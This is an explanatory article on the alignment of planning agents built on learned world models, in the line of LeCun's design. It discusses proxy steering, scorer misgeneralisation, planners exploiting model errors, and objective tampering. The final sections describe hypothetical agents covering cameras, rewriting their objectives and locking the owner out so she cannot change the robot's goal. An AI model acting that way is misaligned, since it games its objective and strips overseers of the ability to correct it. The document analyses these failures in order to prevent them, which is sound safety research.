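Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy. When the robot is at s = 2 and c = 8, one more unit of speed would add about 8 to the true value, and one more unit of care only about 2, so the owner tells the robot to maximise speed. The difference shrinks as the robot speeds up. At s = 5 the two gains are equal, and she tells it to stop. The robot reaches the best possible state with a crude objective because she used that objective only while extra speed added more value than extra care.

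Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of steering guarantees improvement under certain conditions. The robot must change the world slowly compared with how often the person can step in, and it must not destroy resources for no gain. If it might waste them, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to know which attributes matter most at the moment, and the robot must not stop her from changing its objective.

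This is probably the best theoretical support for LeCun's own view of safety. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reports that in 2023 he compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920, and predicted that engineers would make AI safe through iterative refinement. Refinement works in the model because each mistake is small and visible, and because the person is still in charge when she notices it.

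### Pointing at something in a learned model

In these examples, speed and care are numbers anyone can put into a formula. With a learned world model, the owner has to find them first. "The vase" may correspond to a pattern across many of LeWorldModel's 192 unlabelled numbers, or to nothing in particular. The researcher John Wentworth has called this the pointers problem. People want things that are part of their own mental picture of the world, such as vases, friends and fairness, and someone has to find what corresponds to those things in the machine's model, if anything does.

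A goal picture solves part of the problem, since the owner can specify an outcome without knowing what any of the numbers mean. But this works only for outcomes she can show to a camera, which excludes fairness and most of what matters about friends.

Even a pointer that works may fail when the agent's model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the things in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, and the agent can't plan until it has resolved this crisis. Suppose the robot's first model represents the vase as one object with one position, and a guardrail penalises coming within 20 centimetres of that position. A later model represents surfaces and pieces of material instead. If a chip breaks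 off the vase and ends up under the sofa, the old guardrail doesn't determine whether the robot must keep away from the sofa. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases.

In LeCun's design this could happen all the time, because the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed while other parts of the agent keep learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the point in the discussion under his critique of the design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He didn't see how an immutable cost was supposed to work if its inputs are latent variables that change during learning.

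Suppose that number 57 of the 192 tracks the distance to the vase, and that a fixed term penalises states in which it is low. Training rewards accurate prediction and well-spread encodings. Swapping numbers 57 and 112 throughout the encoder and the world model would affect neither, so the training rule doesn't tie the vase to number 57. After more training, number 57 might track the brightness of a lamp instead, and the unchanged term would then penalise dim lamps. In practice, the numbers' meanings would more likely change gradually than suddenly, which might make the change harder to notice.

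Developers can prevent this by freezing the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did for V-JEPA 2-AC, but the agent then can't learn to perceive anything new. In his discussion with Byrnes, Roman Leventov proposed a compromise in which the high-level parts of the world model would change so slowly that the cost, the tools for interpreting the model and people's own understanding could all keep up. He thought those parts might change little in any five-year period. That would severely restrict a machine whose main attraction is that it learns by watching the world.

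### A classifier for kindness

LeCun's 2022 paper includes social drives in the intrinsic cost. The cost would be low when the agent is with people, sees them happy or receives their praise, and high when it sees them in pain. LeCun gives these drives a few phrases and no formula. (His list also has hunger, pain and curiosity, which could give the agent reasons to resist people.) Byrnes therefore worked out for himself how somebody might build the social drives:

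1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves about, perhaps at random.
2. Pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the rest.
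4. Train a neural network to predict this score for any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

An agent could then score extremely well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin. It would have company, joy and constant praise, and no one would be in pain. Byrnes offers this as one of almost endless strange cases in which the score is excellent and the situation is terrible, not as a prediction.

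Better questions would exclude this particular case. One commenter proposed that the cost should depend on how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and free from coercion and manipulation. Byrnes agreed that people could improve on LeCun's sketch. The commenter granted that it could still be hard to make an agent optimize for that judgement, even if the agent understood it.

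Rewording the questions doesn't address Byrnes's more technical objection, which is about generalisation. The network was trained on ordinary frames of a robot among ordinary people, and its scores may be badly wrong when it later has to score situations unlike any of those. In his example, an agent finds that films of happy people lower its cost. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures lower the cost even further, because the frozen network scores them wrongly.

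The critic has the same weakness. It was trained on situations from the agent's past, but it has to evaluate plans that nobody has tried. For an agent that can invent new technology, these might include plans that would radically change the world. An error in the critic can give such a plan a very good score even if the frozen network would have scored the eventual result correctly.

In both cases, the agent's own search makes the errors more dangerous. Suppose a learned scorer wrongly gives a superb score to one plan in 1,000. The chance of finding at least one such plan is about 26% among 300 random plans and above 99.9% among 9,000. The planner then picks that plan because of its superb score. The cross-entropy method makes this worse, since it draws its next samples from near the plans that scored best. This is why Byrnes calls the problem adversarial. Engineers normally use that word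 for inputs that an attacker has designed to fool a network, but here the agent finds such inputs by looking for a low cost.

A similar problem occurs with language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that strong optimisation against a learned evaluator pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

A commenter objected that LeCun's cost would receive latent states instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that the network might then generalise somewhat better, but he thought labelling could become much harder. For example, someone may feel physically well but be in mental distress. If the latent state reflects which of these the agent is attending to, labellers need to know which it is, and they can't tell from the numbers. Another commenter suggested learning from large amounts of video first, so that the scorer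 would know more about human feelings. Byrnes replied that developers would do this anyway and that it leaves the hard part unsolved.

Byrnes thinks LeCun's proposal would almost certainly lead to AIs that want to kill people. He also makes the more modest claim that nobody has a proposal good enough to give strong reason to expect otherwise. The arguments about generalisation support the modest claim well. The stronger claim also depends on how capable the agent is. A scorer's worst errors do harm only if the agent can find and carry out plans that exploit them, and a robot that plans one step ahead won't find a plan as elaborate as setting up a heroin ward.

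### Leventov's repairs

Leventov thinks the design could still work if parts were added. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), whose title refers to LeCun's hierarchy of world models, first proposes an "altruism controller". It would track how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to a plan's cost. When the robot opens a cupboard to look for a knife, self-interested terms such as saving power and finding things out would normally dominate. When it plans a whole day, the happiness of the people around it should weigh more. If the self-interested terms made up an unusually large share of the cost of a day's plan, the controller would trigger new planning at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

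This could catch an agent whose selfish terms had begun to outweigh its social ones. But it wouldn't catch the heroin plan, because the frozen network gives that plan a very high social score and the controller would record it as unusually altruistic. Leventov himself says that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that the robot might tamper with it.

He also suggests adding many critics, each trained to judge whether a plan meets the standards of a discipline such as ethics, physics, psychology or game theory. A bad plan would then have to pass all of them. If two critics each misjudge one plan in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both misjudge only one plan in a million, and a search through 9,000 random plans has less than a 1% chance of finding one. But critics trained on similar data with similar methods would probably make many of the same mistakes, and the search would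 find the bad plans that they all approve.

Leventov sees other obstacles. People disagree about ethics and much else, he isn't sure that a network can learn an abstract discipline by imitation, and the project would need a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion counted, a woman called Alice who thinks she knows good philosophy or physics when she sees it, he still wouldn't have the vaguest idea what code to write. Leventov responded in another post, proposing to train the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. That would at least give a programmer something to start from, but the agent's values would depend on how well the language model had learned them.

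### Submission and empathy

LeCun returned to the subject in August 2025, shortly after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would not threaten humanity (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea. The guardrails he considered essential were submission to humans and empathy, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He added that an agent would also need many simple rules. One example was that a robot shouldn't swing its arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* recounts.

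An engineer could begin to write the knife rule as a cost. With detectors for people and knives, which she can test, a program can compute the arm's predicted speed and its distance from the nearest person. Submission is much harder to write down. If the cost counts disobeyed instructions, someone has to decide whose instructions count, and what the robot should do when the owner asks for the cup and her child tells it to throw the cup out of the window. Empathy seems to be the 2022 social drives under a single name, and Byrnes's objections apply to it unchanged. Submission and empathy also conflict whenever someone orders the robot to hurt another person, so the outcome would depend on how the two guardrails are weighted.

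Hinton disagrees with LeCun about submission. He argued, in the talk that LeCun was answering, that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work and that they should care for people as a mother cares for her child.

LeCun supports his proposal by comparing it to the parental instincts that evolution hard-wired into humans and many other animals. As a side effect, these instincts also lead them to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. The comparison shows that a built-in drive can produce real care, but also that it can respond to things outside its original purpose. Puppies trigger an instinct that evolved to protect babies, presumably because they share some of the same features. An artificial instinct could make similar errors, and nothing guarantees that they would be as benign.

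Byrnes also finds some hope in the human case. Some mechanism in the brain makes most people care about others, so a cost function that does the same probably exists. He guesses that it would take hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, lines of simplified code, but says nobody knows what they are. It might also work only in a creature that grows up in a human body among other humans. In April 2025 he made a similar complaint about "The Era of Experience", an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton on agents that learn from their own experience, and that December he called for a field of "reward function design".

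Byrnes and LeCun disagree most sharply about the order of the work. LeCun expects engineers to refine the objective as they build the machine. Byrnes wants them to find an objective that works before they finish the rest, because they might otherwise publish how to build very capable agents years before anybody knows how to make them care about people.

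## What happens when the planner exploits errors in its world model?

Suppose the robot's owner has written an objective that captures what she wants, and route B, at a cost of 14, really is the best route. But the training recordings never show the robot walking into a sofa, and the world model predicts that the robot can get the cup to the table in 7 seconds by walking straight through the sofa. The planner therefore sends the robot into the sofa.

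Model exploitation occurs when the planner chooses a plan because the world model wrongly predicts a good result for it. The fault is in the prediction, so the owner could read the whole objective without finding it.

### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

A planner that compares many plans will overrate its choice even if the world model is right on average. Suppose every route takes 14 seconds, and the errors in the predicted times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second. The planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time. With 10 routes to choose from, that prediction is too low by 1.54 seconds on average. The average error grows to about 3.24 seconds with 1,000 routes and about 3.8 seconds with 9,000, the number of candidates in the Push-T search.

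James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figure for 10 options, and the figures for more options follow from an approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

Ben-Haim also gives a proof that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let J be the true cost of a plan and Ĵ its predicted cost. The chosen plan has the lowest Ĵ, and the best plan has the lowest J. Then

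J(chosen) − Ĵ(chosen) ≥ J(best) − Ĵ(chosen) ≥ J(best) − Ĵ(best)

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than that of the best plan, the one with the lowest true cost. If the predictions are right on average, the best plan's predicted and true costs are equal on average. The chosen plan's true cost is no lower than the best plan's, so on average the chosen plan costs at least as much as the model predicted.

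The effect shrinks when some options are clearly better than others. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, the average disappointment falls to 0.21 standard deviations, and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper greatly understated the disappointment because of a faulty simulation.

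By itself, the curse makes the owner too optimistic, but it doesn't make the planner choose badly. If the predictions are equally reliable for every route, the route with the shortest predicted time is still the best choice. The planner can choose badly when some predictions are much less reliable than others. Suppose 1,000 routes over familiar ground each take 14 seconds, and 10 routes over unfamiliar ground each take 20 seconds. The predictions have a standard error of 1 second for the familiar routes and 10 seconds for the unfamiliar ones. The shortest predicted time is then about 10.8 seconds among the familiar routes and about 4.6 seconds among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar route, even though all of the unfamiliar routes are slower.

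Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. If the owner expects a route to take 15 seconds, give or take 2, Bayes' rule moves the estimate for the familiar route from 10.8 to 11.6 seconds and the estimate for the unfamiliar one from 4.6 to 14.6, so the planner now prefers the familiar route. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. For a world model, that means knowing how large its errors are for each plan, including plans unlike anything in its training data.

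### Which errors change the choice

An error that affects every plan equally can be harmless. Suppose three plans would end 1, 2 and 3 metres from the goal. If the model predicts 4, 5 and 6 metres, every prediction is off by 3 metres, but the planner still picks the first plan, which is the best. If the model predicts 2, 1.5 and 2.5 metres, no prediction is off by more than 1 metre, but the planner wrongly picks the second plan.

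Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated the prediction error shared by all action sequences from the error that differs between them. They ran 300 action sequences from the same starting point in a simulator and compared each outcome with the world model's prediction. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six combinations, correcting only the error that differed between sequences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. This doesn't always hold, because a shared error can also change the ranking of the sequences when the cost is a squared distance. In a separate study of LeWorldModel on two tasks, correcting the shared error worked better.

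Min and colleagues also compared the 30 sequences that LeWorldModel predicted would be best with the 30 that scored best when the encoder processed their real outcomes. The two groups shared an average of 2.6 to 4.1 sequences, depending on the task, and picking 30 at random would give about 3. This suggests that much of the final narrowing followed the model's errors. It doesn't mean that the search as a whole was useless, because the sequences came from the planner's own search and were probably much alike.

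More accurate prediction doesn't always help if the planner's objective is also flawed. In a two-room task, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned predictions with exact ones, and the success rate fell slightly. The agent stopped short of the goal where moving closer would at first have scored worse on the objective. With the learned model, it solved 11 of the 16 problems it had failed with exact predictions, possibly because the model's errors happened to hide that initial worsening.

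How much can a planner lose through wrong predictions? If no predicted cost among the plans it considers is off by more than ε, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best:

J(chosen) ≤ Ĵ(chosen) + ε ≤ Ĵ(best) + ε ≤ J(best) + 2ε

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) builds a theory around this largest gap. Developers usually measure a world model's average error on recordings, but a planner searches through plans unlike those recordings, and a low average error doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for them. The direction of the error also matters. The robot misses a shortcut if the model predicts 30 seconds for a route that takes 12, but it walks into the sofa if the model predicts 7 seconds for a route through it.

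### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search ends in such a plan. They paused the planner after every round, ran its current plan in a simulator, and recorded whether it reached the goal. Then they returned the agent to the start and resumed the search.

The effect was clearest with DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with the usual 300 samples and 30 rounds. Over 148 problems, its success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30. In a search of 60 rounds, it fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, while the true cost rose after round 11.

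Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that the plan will reach the goal but it doesn't. They compare such a plan to a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat with great confidence.

To compare planners, they calculated what share of the problems solved by the plan from at least one round the final plan failed. On Wall, this was 52%. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, some of which used MPPI, a planner that averages its sampled plans and gives more weight to those with low predicted costs. The final plan failed between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved in seven combinations, and at most 8% in the other six.

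The decline on Wall occurred because predicted cost became a less reliable way to rank the candidates. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs after 10 rounds, but only 44% was after 20. The early rounds mostly removed bad plans, so by the later rounds the remaining candidates differed more in the model's scoring errors than in their actual quality.

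Bad plans were hard to recognise before they were carried out. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of failing plans from working ones and 0.5 means guessing, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. A test of how far the predicted end state lay from the training data scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other tests for unfamiliar predictions reached 0.63. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame would be. This weakens one of the advantages of planning, which is that a person can inspect the prediction before the robot moves, because the person would see a realistic picture of success even when the plan was going to fail.

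Limiting the size of the actions didn't solve the problem either. Keeping every action within the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it on Cube and in the two-room task. Most of the bad plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' repair relies on the fact that a plan has two parts that should agree, the actions and the predicted states. Their round-trip check works like this:

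1. Train a small network on the recordings to work out, from two successive latent states, what the actions between them added up to.
2. Run a candidate plan through the world model as usual.
3. Apply the small network to each pair of successive predicted states.
4. Compare its answers with the actions in the plan, and add a penalty to the predicted cost for any mismatch.

The network estimates the sum of five actions because these world models predict only one state for every five actions. Steps of 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1 move the agent as far as steps of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the network can't tell from the states before and after which five actions the agent took. An earlier method, ACID, compares individual actions. When Tian and colleagues used individual actions as the target, success on Wall was 64%, compared with 76% for the sum.

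The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. If r is the mismatch and λ its weight, the planner prefers a good plan to a bad one when

λ × [r(bad) − r(good)] > Ĵ(good) − Ĵ(bad)

The right-hand side is the bad plan's mistaken advantage under the model. The bad plan only has to be inconsistent enough with its own prediction to outweigh that advantage.

The table shows the check's effect in all thirteen combinations, without replanning. Among the problems solved in at least one round, "Lost" is the share that the final plan failed without the check. CEM is the cross-entropy method.

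| World model | Task | Planner | Lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (two-joint arm) | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
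| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | Two rooms | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | Two rooms | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | Maze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check improved all seven of the planners that lost many problems, five of them by a statistically significant amount. It takes minutes to train, and on Wall and Cube it added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time. But it lowered success for five of the other six planners, so a developer needs to find out whether a planner needs the check before adding it. On Reacher it helped only a little, probably because the effects of turning two joints don't simply add together.

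The result on Wall comes from an unusual inconsistency in the published training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The world model learned both rates. The search then found plans with oversized actions that the model wrongly predicted would end at the goal. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, success without the check rose to 82%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

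So most of the failure on Wall came from a defect in the data, and the 52% is not a typical rate for world models. Four of the seven badly affected combinations are on Wall. The other three, two on Cube and one on Reacher, are better evidence that the problem is more general. The model's error on held-out recordings looked normal, so the usual test did not reveal the defect, but the search still exploited it.

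A simulator makes such a study possible because it can return the agent to the same start for each of 30 plans. The results show that a longer search can replace a working plan with a failing one, but not how often this would happen to a household robot. The agents planned 25 actions ahead in simple scenes, and the worst outcome was a missed target. A larger world model trained on more varied data might make fewer errors. But its planner would probably also search longer over a larger space of actions, which would give it more opportunities to find the errors that remain.

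### Training the world model for the search

Another approach is to improve the world model where the planner is likely to go wrong. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, mainly with planning by gradient descent. In a maze, gradient descent lowered the predicted distance to the goal but not the true distance. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans at random, showed almost no such gap. Tian and colleagues' results agree for the maze, where the cross-entropy method lost no problems, but its failures on Wall and Cube mean that random sampling offers no general protection.

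Agrawal and colleagues call their first method online world modelling. The planner makes a plan, a simulator shows what would actually happen, and the world model trains on the result. In the robot's case, the planner would propose walking through the sofa, the simulator would show the collision, and the model would learn from it. This requires an accurate simulator, which developers usually don't have for real homes.

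The second method, adversarial world modelling, needs only the existing recordings. For each recorded step, an algorithm looks for the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the model's prediction error. The model then learns to predict the recorded next state from the changed state and action.

The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task, with replanning after every step of the world model.

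| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online training | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Online training's failure is surprising because the method trains the model on the mistakes that its planner exploits. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work. Three small tasks are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but their explanation is plausible. After adversarial training, the predicted cost changed more smoothly as the actions changed, and the search encountered fewer misleading dips in cost, whereas online training had little effect on either.

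Adversarial training teaches the model not to change its predictions drastically when its inputs change slightly. It doesn't teach the model what would really happen after the altered action, because the correct answer in training is still the recorded outcome. The training can remove some false shortcuts near the recordings, but there is no reason to expect it to correct a prediction about a sofa that the recordings never cover. Very large alterations of the latent state also made planning worse.

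Agrawal and colleagues report that the method cuts planning time by a factor of ten or more, with similar or better success. On Push-T, with a single graphics processor, gradient descent took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to plan one sequence, while the cross-entropy method took between a few minutes and more than half an hour. The researchers also planned human body movements with 48 action dimensions, using recordings of real people. At the longest horizon, the cross-entropy method did worse than gradient descent even with the original world model. Neither experiment involved a physical robot, and Agrawal and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the method could run fast enough on one.

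A learned cost needs similar training, because it has to score the model's predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) trained a cost on real frames and applied it to predicted states. With one published world model, the cost's error rose by 74%. Training the cost on both real and predicted states reduced the increase to 11%. With another world model, the increase was only 3% even without this training, so a developer who tested only that model would have missed the problem. The critic in LeCun's design would also have to score predicted states.

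### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Smith and Winkler's remedy needs an estimate of how reliable each prediction is. An ensemble offers one. Developers train several world models on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where the recordings cover a situation well and disagree elsewhere, so the planner can add their disagreement to the cost:

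adjusted cost = average predicted cost + λ × disagreement

Suppose five world models predict 6, 7, 9, 14 and 19 seconds for the line through the sofa, and 13, 14, 14, 14 and 15 for route B. The averages are 11 and 14, so a planner that used only the averages would still choose the line through the sofa. The standard deviations are about 4.9 and 0.6. With λ = 1, adding λ times the standard deviation to each average gives 15.9 and 14.6, so the planner chooses route B.

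The idea is older than the latent world models discussed here. PETS (2018) planned with an ensemble of learned models, and MOPO and MOReL (both 2020) penalised regions where the model was uncertain when an agent learned from a fixed set of recordings.

Tian and colleagues tested an ensemble of the published model and four retrained ones on Wall. It raised success from 39% to 61%, while the round-trip check reached 76%. The faulty positions may explain the difference. Like Leventov's critics, models trained on the same data can share a mistake, which leaves no disagreement to penalise.

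The penalty also discourages good plans in unfamiliar places. With a low λ, the planner still exploits errors, and with a high one, the robot stays close to what its recordings show, even if there is a better route that is safe. Running five world models takes about five times as many predictions per search, unless the planner considers fewer candidates.

### Mistakes that replanning can't undo

Most benchmarks allow replanning, which makes the agent more useful but can hide how often a single search goes wrong. In the published test for Wall, each search stops after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. 54% of Tian and colleagues' trials succeeded with the first plan, and 88% had succeeded by the end of the second.

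Replanning doesn't always help so much. On Cube, it raised success from 64% with a single plan to 70%. Replanning gives the agent a new observation but doesn't change its world model. After bumping into the sofa, the robot knows exactly where it is, but its model may still predict that the quickest way to the table is straight ahead. Adding the round-trip check to each search raised success on Cube with replanning to 81%.

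In these benchmarks, a failed plan leaves the agent or the cube in the wrong place, and the next plan can start from there. A later plan can't repair a broken vase, though. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is badly wrong and the errors are independent. Over 100 trips, the robot loses little if a bad plan only wastes a few seconds, but if a bad plan causes permanent damage, the chance of at least one such accident is 63%. Replanning more often shortens the time the robot follows a bad plan, but the first action may be the harmful one, and each new search is another chance for the planner to exploit an error in the model.

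An agent that keeps learning could add its collision with the sofa to the recordings and stop making that mistake. It could learn about the vase in the same way, but only after breaking it.

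## Would the agent tamper with its own objective?

Suppose the owner gives her robot a new job, clearing dirty cups from the kitchen table, and sets a penalty of 1 per minute for every cup in the camera image. Hanging a tea towel over the camera brings this penalty to zero. The planner can find that plan even with a perfect world model, because the model correctly predicts that the image will contain no cups once the towel is up.

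Objective tampering means altering the objective, or its inputs, to get a better score. An agent can do this in three places. The examples come from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

- *The sensors that feed the objective.* A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.
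- *The objective's code or weights.* In some versions of Super Mario, a certain sequence of moves makes the game run any code the player likes. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.
- *The people or data that train the objective.* Social media algorithms may already influence users' moods to get more likes, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested.

Exploiting a badly chosen objective is different from tampering with it. For example, the agent that flipped a Lego brick to raise its underside did not alter its reward function or its sensors.

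### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would fool their own sensors if they could. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program for the box, which can rewrite the agent's next observation before it arrives. The agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau considered four of them:

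- An agent that maximises a reward signal programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- An agent whose goal depends only on its observations has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation has the box produce something easy to predict.
- An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about the world doesn't keep using the box, because the box hides the part of the world it has yet to learn about.

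The reward-maximising agent needs some confidence that the box works. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, and doing without it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent therefore turns to the box, at the latest, when

p > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent has to be 67% sure of the box if honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and 91% sure if it earns 0.9. Higher rewards for honest work therefore delay the switch to tampering, but the agent can keep exploring until it is sure enough.

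Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-maximising agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive. The box already supplies full reward, so the agent only has to protect the program that operates it. They suggest that an agent with a goal might first look for safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

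DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel resemble the agent whose goal depends on observations, since holding a printed copy of the goal image in front of the camera should give a very low cost. Their success rates don't show whether they would try this, because the simulated agents can't reach their cameras, and a world model trained without examples of this has no basis for predicting the result.

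### Scoring the inferred state

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that an agent should first infer the state of the world from its observations and actions, then score that inferred state. Hibbard compared this with how he judges his dogs' happiness. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he considers them reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

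One of his examples shows why such an agent would leave a delusion box alone. The world contains a switch that can take a new, random value every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent scores 1 whenever it has correctly predicted the switch's next value. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average score is

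(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

The agent can also fake its own view of the switch, but this doesn't move the switch, and the agent would then have to guess, scoring 0.5 on average. It does better by keeping its view clear. Similarly, a robot that scores the inferred state of the kitchen gains nothing from the towel, because the cups are still on the table in its model and are now harder to pick up.

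Hibbard showed this for two examples but did not prove it for agents in general. He also noted that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe its environment. The method requires the designer to specify something in a model the agent has not yet learned, which brings back the pointers problem. It also requires the model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

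Whether a latent state is the kind of inferred state that Hibbard had in mind depends on the model. LeWorldModel's encoder compresses one frame at a time, so when the lens is covered, its encoding describes only the covered lens. LeCun's full design comes closer, since it has a memory and its world model fills in what the sensors miss. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations rewards it for tracking something hidden only if later observations could reveal it. Remembering the cups therefore improves the model's predictions only if the towel sometimes comes off.

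Using the same camera for the planner and the objective gives some protection, because the towel also blinds the planner, which may need the image to act well. An owner who installs a second camera just to monitor the table removes this protection, because the robot can then cover that camera and still see where it is going.

### Which objective scores the future?

The robot could also tamper with the code that defines its objective. Suppose the current objective rewards it with 1 point per cup cleared, and an altered one would give it 100 points whatever happens. The robot can spend the evening either clearing 10 cups or rewriting its objective and clearing none.

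| Plan | Score under the objective it will then hold | Score under its present objective |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cups | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the objective | 100 | 0 |

An agent that scores each future by the objective it will then hold rewrites its code. An agent that scores each future by its present objective sees an evening with no cups cleared, and declines. In the notation used for planning, the second agent, planning at time k, minimises

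C_k(s_(k+1)) + C_k(s_(k+2)) + …

where C_k is the cost function it has now. The first agent replaces C_k in each term with whatever cost function will be in force at that later time.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of scoring by the present objective to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed theoretical machines that could rewrite any part of their own code. Hibbard proved a version of the result, showing that an agent will never change its utility function if it does so only when the present function rates the change as a strict improvement. His proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program, which isn't true of a robot whose computer is in the room where it works.

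The planners described so far score plans by the present objective because their programs pass every predicted state to the current cost function. A developer could lose this property by training a network to predict the score the agent will receive. If tampering has ever raised the received score, the network can learn to predict higher scores for plans that include tampering.

### What the agent assumes about its later choices

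Scoring by the present objective removes the agent's reason to rewrite it, but the agent may still have a reason to stop others from rewriting it. Suppose the robot has two hours and can clear 10 items an hour. After the first hour, the owner will come in and change its objective from clearing cups to clearing plates. The robot could lock the kitchen door to keep her out, which would take as long as clearing 2 cups.

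| The robot's assumption about the second hour | Cups cleared if it leaves the door open | Cups cleared if it locks the door |
|---|---|---|
| It will follow whatever objective it then has | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| It will go on clearing cups in any case | 10 + 10 = 20 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

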